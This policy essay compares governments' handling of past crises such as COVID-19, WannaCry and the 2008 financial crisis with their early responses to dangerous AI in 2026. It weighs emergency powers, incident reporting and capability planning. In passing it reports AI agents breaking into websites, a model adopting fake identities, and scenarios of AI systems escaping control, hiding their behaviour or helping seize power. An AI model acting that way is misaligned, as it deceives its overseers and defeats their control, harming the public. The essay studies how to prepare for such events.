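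Hospitals could have avoided the WannaCry attack by installing a patch that Microsoft had issued in March, about two months earlier. The health service's technology agency had told them to install it. The agency had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. A lone security researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address that the malware checked before it ran. Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre only months before, and its experts coordinated the response with private firms, largely through informal contacts.

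Britain learned from this. The government centralised its response to cyberattacks and added cyber risks to its central emergency arrangements. New regulations in 2018 imposed security duties on essential services such as hospitals and water companies, and the health service paid for newer software and central monitoring. Little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act.

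The 2018 rules covered English hospitals but did little about their suppliers, and the next serious attack came through a supplier. In June 2024 criminals locked the systems of Synnovis, a private company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. Ministers introduced a bill in November 2025 to bring more suppliers under the rules.

Attacks by people using AI agents rose from September 2026, and both British and American authorities have issued warnings. The capacity built after 2017 helps with issuing warnings, since Britain now has a respected body whose warnings people read. It does less to make thousands of hospitals, councils and small firms act on them, which was the failure in 2017.

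AI also shortens the time defenders have to install patches. A hospital that installed every patch within 30 days would have been safe from WannaCry with about a month to spare. If attackers can use an AI model to turn a newly published patch into a working attack in one day, the same hospital is exposed for the other 29. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can already find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The American clearinghouse at least addresses the right problem, because it tries to get the most urgent patches out first, but the Treasury, which leads it, failed to keep an intruder out of one of its own bureaus. The June order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools.

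Neither country's system was designed for incidents without an attacker, such as the one caused by OpenAI's rogue agents. After WannaCry, investigators looked for a culprit and found a group linked to North Korea. When a company's own agents break into someone else's website, the company is the most likely to know about it and has the most to lose from reporting it. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded from these failures that voluntary reports had not been enough. It wants a duty to report incidents, which banks and hospitals have had for years, along with power to investigate them and a government response plan in place before the next one.

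### Britain, the European Union and China

In 2023, Britain became the first country to set up a government institute for testing advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and one of its reports described an Anthropic model taking on several fake identities. Britain has been better at noticing AI risks than it was with COVID-19. But the institute depends on companies' goodwill and can't stop a release. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it then put the bill off. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (December 2026) set out what Andy Burnham's government still has to do.

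Britain also depends on Washington for access. The June directive covered every foreign national, which on its face included the British testers who had examined the model days earlier. Testing by an ally is much less useful if the ally can lose access overnight.

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law on advanced AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through the process, after ChatGPT appeared. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them or order a model off the market. The 10²⁵ figure is the sort of published threshold De Mooy wants, but it will become outdated as training becomes more efficient.

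The EU has found it harder to implement its AI rules than to pass them. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone most of them by up to 16 months, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Industry and the American government had also been pressing for lighter rules. Companies that had prepared on time could reasonably regret it, and the next deadline will be a little less credible.

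China acted early, though mostly out of concern about political content rather than the dangers of advanced AI. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment that focuses on such content, and register with the internet regulator, before offering many generative AI services to the public. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks officials should monitor. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report major cyber incidents within an hour.

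On paper this is closer to an AI emergency system than anything in Washington, but it may not work in practice. Doctors in Wuhan had reasons to keep quiet despite the new reporting system, and an engineer at a Chinese AI company whose model had misbehaved could have similar reasons. Foreigners would probably hear of the problem late. Chinese companies also publish models that anyone can download. No government can recall those, so an American order like the one in June will have less effect each time a Chinese model catches up.

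### Whether governments are being left behind

In late November the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish summary of a *New York Times* report. Legislatures have been slow to regulate AI. The United States has no federal law on frontier models, Britain has postponed its own, and the EU has had trouble applying the law it passed.

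Commerce officials acted three days after the release of Fable 5, far faster than the Fed did with Silicon Valley Bank. An administration that disliked regulation changed its mind within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do, before anyone had used it to cause a disaster. Officials acted without a consensus, and if anything too abruptly, though Krakovna had feared in 2020 that nobody would act on AI until there was one.

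The American government can act quickly when one person can decide, but its policy has been hard to predict. Between May and September it dropped a 90-day review, signed a weaker one, forced a company to withdraw its products, vetted another company's customers and then praised the industry for policing itself. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", and a developer trying to follow the rules would have had to guess what they were.

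The US government's messages about cryptography seem similarly muddled. On 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same week the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptographic standards. Both can be right, since replacing encryption takes years and it is sensible to begin before the danger arrives. But a bank manager who saw only one statement would misjudge how urgent the job was.

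The scores below are rougher than those for past crises, because the episode isn't over and China's record is hard to see from outside.

| Task | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Mixed: tests leading models, but learned of some incidents late | Good: early and skilled testing | Mixed: depends on companies' reports | Unclear |
| Deciding | Fast, but without public criteria | Poor: put off its law | Good, then hesitant | Good on content, little known on other risks |
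| Delivering | Mixed: met most deadlines, but one blunt order cut off everyone | Good at testing, no power to stop a release | Mixed: late standards | Good at registration, emergency plans untried |
| Coordinating | Good with companies, poor with allies | Good, but dependent on Washington | Mixed | Unclear |
| Learning | Mixed: better testing after June, still no statute | Mixed: stronger after WannaCry, slow on suppliers | Too early to say | Too early to say |

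The American score for deciding could rise or fall a lot. If Congress passes something like the MONITOR Act, the improvised approvals of 2026 will look like a first draft of a proper system, much as the Fed's emergency loans of 2008 gave it programmes to reuse in 2020. If it doesn't, the arrangement will depend on the preferences of whoever is president, and a successor could abandon it as easily as Trump's health secretary cancelled the mRNA contracts.

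## What the cases share and which pandemic lessons transfer to AI

Almost every government in these cases handled some of the five tasks much better than others. The table reduces each earlier score to one word. Where a score changed over time, the table gives the earlier one. "Mixed" includes governments that did one part of a task well and another part badly. The table omits China's handling of AI because too little of it is visible from outside.

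| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Delivering | Coordinating | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Britain | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor |
| COVID-19, South Korea | Good | Good | Mixed | Good | Good |
| COVID-19, Taiwan | Good | Good | Mixed | Good | Good |
| COVID-19, Canada | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Mixed |
| COVID-19, China | Poor | Mixed | Good | Poor | Mixed |
| Swine flu 1976, United States | Good | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
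| COVID-19 tests, United States | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| COVID-19 vaccines, United States | Barely tested | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Poor |
| Financial crisis | Poor | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| Year 2000 bug | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good | Poor |
| Ozone layer | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Nuclear weapons | Good | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| AI so far, United States | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
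| AI so far, Britain | Good | Poor | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| AI so far, European Union | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Too early |

Governments rarely failed completely at delivering. Most carried out at least part of what they decided, and the American COVID-19 test is the only case with a poor score. Scores for deciding varied far more, with ten of the 12 past cases rated either good or poor. They also tend to match the scores for coordinating. Five past cases are good at both, three are poor at both, and none is good at one and poor at the other. Part of that match may be a halo effect, because anyone who knows that a case went well is likely to score it generously on every measure.

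The same country can decide well in one crisis and poorly in another. The United States scores poorly on deciding for its swine flu and testing programmes, but well for its vaccine programme and the response to the financial crisis, much of which it led. In both good cases, the damage was already obvious. South Korea and Taiwan made good decisions before much damage had occurred, but they remembered a similar disease. The governments that protected the ozone layer also acted early, but they had years to do it and few companies to deal with. Britain and the American testing programme had none of these advantages. Canada decided late despite its experience of SARS.

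For AI, this suggests that governments will probably make good decisions after a disaster that nobody can dispute, but to do so before one, they will need either practice or plenty of time.

Governments learned well in only three of the twelve past cases: South Korea, Taiwan and the ozone layer. In the other nine, at least part of the lesson faded or nobody acted on it.

None of these counts is a success rate, because people picked most of these cases for how they turned out.

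### When a crisis leads to reform

In March 2026 Chatham House compared the financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19 to see what an AI crisis might change. It was asking whether each crisis produced lasting rules and institutions, which is a different question from whether governments handled the crisis well. It concluded that the response in 2008 succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

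- symmetric harm: all the major economies had failing banks, so none gained by holding back
- existing capacity: central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already there
- clarity about the cause: officials understood how financial panics spread
- concentrated authority: a few officials could act without the usual vetoes

WannaCry led to reform within Britain for similar reasons, but to little internationally. COVID-19 was large enough to force cooperation, but governments argued about the virus's origin, expertise became partisan, and the WHO couldn't enforce anything. Even the Pandemic Agreement that WHO members have since adopted contains no binding commitments on vaccine sharing or funding.

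Three cases can't show which of four conditions mattered, especially when only one clearly met all four. Other cases help, but the judgements in this table are rough.

| Case | Symmetric harm | Existing capacity | Clear cause | Concentrated authority | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | No | Yes | Mostly | No | New international rules on reporting outbreaks |
| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasting legal powers |
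| Ozone hole, 1985 | Partly | Partly | Not at first | No | A treaty that nearly ended CFCs |
| Iraq's secret nuclear programme, 1991 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Stricter inspections, but optional |
| Mythos and Fable 5, 2026 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Company promises and a testing framework, no law |

Reform doesn't seem to require symmetric harm. SARS hit a handful of places, and governments still rewrote the rules for every country. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, one of Chatham House's own examples, led to binding conventions on nuclear safety, although the Soviet Union suffered far more than most of the countries that signed them. Existing capacity is the best-supported condition, since every reform in the table had at least some of it. Concentrated authority was not enough in 2026, when one American official could force a company to withdraw its models but couldn't make a law.

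The ozone treaty produced the strongest reform even though it met the fewest conditions. The companies with the most to lose came to see that they could profit from the ban, a factor the list leaves out. Elsewhere in the same paper, Chatham House says that reforms last only when incentives support them, and that condition should probably replace symmetric harm on the list. An AI accident that hurts one country much more than others could still lead to reform, but no AI company yet has the equivalent of a substitute for CFCs to sell.

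### Lessons that transfer

If infections double every three days, a government that waits a week for everyone to agree faces an outbreak about five times as large. The inquiry into Britain's response found that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. It also found that milder, voluntary steps before 16 March 2020 might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

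AI also improves exponentially on some measures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in August 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, that length would grow about sixfold during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay.

The lesson about lead time therefore transfers to AI, but the way of estimating harm does not. Infections lead to deaths at a fairly predictable rate, while nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when it can work for twice as long. People also disagree about whether progress is speeding up. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress since its Mythos models, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no speed-up as of August.

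Governments can act without consensus by agreeing in advance on what would trigger action. Someone who expects AI to stall and someone who expects it to race ahead can accept the same rule, because the first thinks it will never apply. IFP suggests such a rule for automated AI research. If that research crossed a threshold for severe risk, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Such a rule would also answer Russell Alexander's 1976 question about what evidence should change the plan.

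The difficulty is choosing the threshold. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments in which groups had to pay to avoid a shared catastrophe. When players were unsure where the danger began, they no longer contributed enough to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. A government may therefore do better to set a slightly arbitrary threshold and revise it on a schedule than to wait for scientists to find the right one.

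The lesson that governments should settle legal powers in advance also transfers to AI. South Korea could authorise COVID-19 tests quickly because the law was already in place, whereas Britain had to work out its lockdown during the emergency. For AI, officials would need the power to make a developer withdraw a model, to make a cloud company stop running a copy of it, and to inspect both companies. In June 2026, the US government improvised, using an export law and relying on a company's cooperation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

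Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to go much further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think an international halt to frontier AI will be necessary. They argue that governments should build the legal and technical means for one now, which they call an Off Switch, even though most people don't yet agree it should be used. They say people who doubt that AI could cause extinction might still want it, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism. The 1976 swine flu programme showed that it is sensible to separate building the ability to act from deciding to use it.

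Emergency powers are riskier with AI than with disease because they could help a president or general who wanted to use AI to seize power. Whoever drafts them needs to plan for an emergency in which the government itself is the danger, for example by giving courts a quick way to review an order. One of IFP's tests for any early measure is that it should not create a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

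Governments also need to practise using their emergency powers. In April 2026 the WHO ran Exercise Polaris II, a two-day simulation in which 26 countries and more than 600 experts responded to an invented bacterium, according to NDTV's *WHO Simulates Global Outbreak Response To Boost Readiness For The Next Pandemic*. Countries activated their real emergency structures instead of discussing what they would do. An AI version could start on a Friday night with a report that a model is running on computers its developer doesn't control. Starting at the beginning of the crisis would avoid the mistake of Exercise Cygnus, which began in the seventh week. *Pandemic-preparedness analogy for AI governance*, a short post by a business consultant (Neely, 2026), suggests asking of any plan what would happen in the first 48 hours, who already has authority to act, and when anyone last tested it. Most of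 the plans in these cases would have lacked a good answer to at least one of those questions.

### Capability-based planning for AI

Britain planned for a narrow set of scenarios and so lacked mass testing, which would have helped against both influenza and a coronavirus. The lesson, to build capabilities that serve many scenarios, transfers to AI and probably matters more there. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* points out that every pandemic threat involves a biological agent, whereas AI emergencies could involve terrorists, foreign governments or the AI system itself, so a plan for any one of these is even less likely to fit the emergency that occurs.

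Mengesha and colleagues tried to do this systematically in an August 2026 pilot. They considered four threats: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and a small group using AI to seize power. For each threat they chose three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few people have the dangerous ability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. They then looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers per threat, preferring the more severe when several fit. They found just under 30 scenarios.

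They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with its target, such as cutting off a deployed model. Raters considered one capability in one scenario at a time and judged whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could field it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would change the outcome and how much harm using it would do to others. These ratings aren't combined into a single number, so a government can set its own rule for choosing capabilities, such as taking only those that help in many scenarios and do little harm.

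The gap between the capabilities the scenarios required and those a competent government could field without preparing was 62% for loss of control and 57% for seizures of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Health agencies and cybersecurity centres already exist, but no equivalent body has practised recapturing an AI system.

Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 ready only about 28% of the time. A government that is fairly well prepared on each capability may therefore be hardly prepared for loss of control.

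Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every decision rule, so governments could start with these before they agree about risk. But that would not be enough, because getting institutions moving was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model was decisive in 32%.

The team rightly treats these findings as tentative, because it rated so few of the capabilities. Scenarios within one threat differed about as much as the threats differed from each other, which weakens the contrast between loss of control and biology. The scenarios were not weighted by likelihood, so the results also depend on which ones are in the library, and these lean towards worlds where AI advances quickly. The method covers which capabilities to hold but not when to use them.

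Its assumption of a generally competent government also looks generous after 2020. Raters in 2019 could reasonably have expected such a government to produce a working test for a new virus within weeks. South Korea did, but the United States, which was ranked first in the world for preparedness, did not. The gap for biological attacks may therefore be wider than 38% in practice.

Britain could apply this method through its National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026. But the national risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure, not as a possible sudden emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what an AI emergency would require. A government resilience paper in July 2026 gave a lot of attention to frontier AI and promised a National Cyber Action Plan, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity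 at center of UK resilience plan* (2026). The pilot found the smallest gap for cyberattacks, so Britain may be putting its effort where it is already strongest.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined three US scenarios in depth: an AI system that speeds up its own development and escapes control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and a publicly released model that helps people make biological weapons. For each, it considered how officials would detect the threat, pass the warning to someone senior, and respond. The second step is easy to overlook. A junior official who receives an alarming report might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who sees nothing dangerous in an AI that is good at AI research. Canada's news-scanning team had much the same trouble in 2020.

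The paper assesses rules that President Trump has since withdrawn, so it is now mostly useful as history. Some of its ten recommendations are still relevant, such as placing inspectors inside AI companies, which the SAFE AI Act would do. The paper also recommended an AI emergency office modelled on the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19. In 2025 the Trump administration left that pandemic office almost without staff. An office can't do much without staff, though legal powers can survive neglect, as South Korea's did.

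Leading AI developers publish safety policies that say which abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will add when a model reaches them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that these policies concentrate on preventing failure and say little about how companies, governments and cloud providers would work together after one. It proposes a public registry in which each organisation would respond to scenarios written by an authority, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. Officials could then see where two plans relied on the same people, or where everyone had left a step to someone else.

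The weakness, as the paper acknowledges, is that companies have reasons to stay vague, because a precise promise limits what they can do later. The paper suggests bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act as promised. Without some such penalty, companies could neglect their filed plans as British officials neglected the lessons of Cygnus.

### Lessons that transfer in part

Early detection works in a pandemic because an outbreak leaves evidence in many places. A doctor can notice strange cases, a laboratory can test samples, and foreign analysts can read the local news, so a government would struggle to hide the outbreak. The first evidence of a dangerous AI system is usually in its developer's own records, and the developer may prefer not to disclose it.

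Lawmakers have adopted the reporting part of the lesson. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 24 hours when people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law, which applies from January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European code also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make honest reporting a little less risky for developers.

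A deadline doesn't guarantee a report, though, as Canada's disease agency found in 2020. Reports are also useless unless the officials who receive them can check what happened and act on it. AI needs a substitute for the independent doctor, such as inspectors inside companies or employees with legal protection when they raise the alarm. Earlier warning is possible with AI because a developer can see what a new model can do before outsiders get it, whereas nobody gets months of notice that a particular virus is about to appear.

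That notice makes it worth paying for defences in advance. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* calls the interval before a new ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and presents Operation Warp Speed as a model for using it. Markets underpay for such defences because the benefits go to everyone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that hides a flaw in a company's AI for use in a future war. The flaw doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has too little reason to look for it. IFP estimates that about $100 million a year is spent on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment, which is less than 1% of what Warp Speed cost.

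Warp Speed's model fits cyberattacks best, since defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers and install repairs quickly. Time is short. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that China already has models with similar hacking abilities or will have them in a little under a year. Biological defences take longer to build and distribute, so IFP would also restrict some tools and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic because they think biology is much easier to turn into a weapon than to defend against.

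Warp Speed is least useful as a model for preventing loss of control. The government could order vaccines in advance because it knew what a vaccine was and how to test one. Nobody can yet specify a method for keeping a highly capable AI system under control, or run a trial that would prove it works. It would still be worthwhile to fund several teams trying different approaches, as Warp Speed did, but officials could not promise a delivery date.

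Public trust mattered so much in the pandemic because nearly everyone had to cooperate by staying at home, isolating when ill and accepting a vaccine. Countries with more trust had fewer infections. Shutting down a dangerous model would need the cooperation of only a few companies and cloud providers, so a government that few people trust might manage it. Trust would matter more beforehand, when voters decide whether to accept costly rules, and afterwards if officials asked people to stop using services they relied on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* cites a poll in which 32% of Americans trusted AI, but distrust of AI is different from distrust of government and may even make strict rules easier to pass.

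The related lesson, that officials should invite open disagreement, transfers completely to AI. Officials drew out too little dissent over swine flu in 1976, and some were hostile to dissent over COVID-19 in 2020. AI experts disagree far more than epidemiologists did, and many of the most knowledgeable work for the companies officials would regulate. A government that heard only one side could easily be wrong, and it couldn't expect the other side to believe its later warnings.

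How much governments learn from a small emergency depends on how closely it resembles the large one, as South Korea's reuse of its Zika procedure showed. Governments should learn a good deal about major cyberattacks by AI agents from minor ones, since the victims, investigators and repairs are similar. They may learn less from a minor loss of control, because catching a system that fails to hide what it is doing shows officials how to catch clumsy systems, and the most dangerous system might not be clumsy. That system could also be the first that anyone notices, in which case governments would have no earlier incident to learn from.

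Small incidents are still useful for the parts of a response that don't depend on the threat, such as knowing whom to call. Governments could learn more from each AI incident by asking whether the same response would have worked if the model had been more capable.

### The lesson that does not transfer

Lockdowns and border closures work because a respiratory virus spreads between people who are near each other. An AI system spreads by copying files between computers, so keeping people at home would do nothing to stop it, and might even help it spread if fewer staff were left in the data centres. Whether lockdowns were right in 2020 is bitterly disputed, but the answer has almost no bearing on whether governments should restrict AI.

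The nearest AI counterpart to a lockdown would be isolating machines, by disconnecting data centres or blocking access to a model. In the pilot, some threats required the power to contain computers, models, deployed systems and infrastructure only in their worst scenarios, which was true of no other kind of capability. Lockdowns fell on whole populations, whereas most of the burden of isolating machines would fall at first on a few companies and their customers, who can challenge an order in court or ask for compensation. The comparison would become much closer if officials had to disconnect large parts of the internet.

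Governments fall back on blunt measures when they lack precise ones, and this lesson from lockdowns does carry over to AI. Mass testing might have let some countries avoid a lockdown, and a reliable nationality check might have let Americans keep access to Fable 5. In a future AI emergency, the precise tool might be a way for cloud companies to find and stop every copy of one model without affecting other models.
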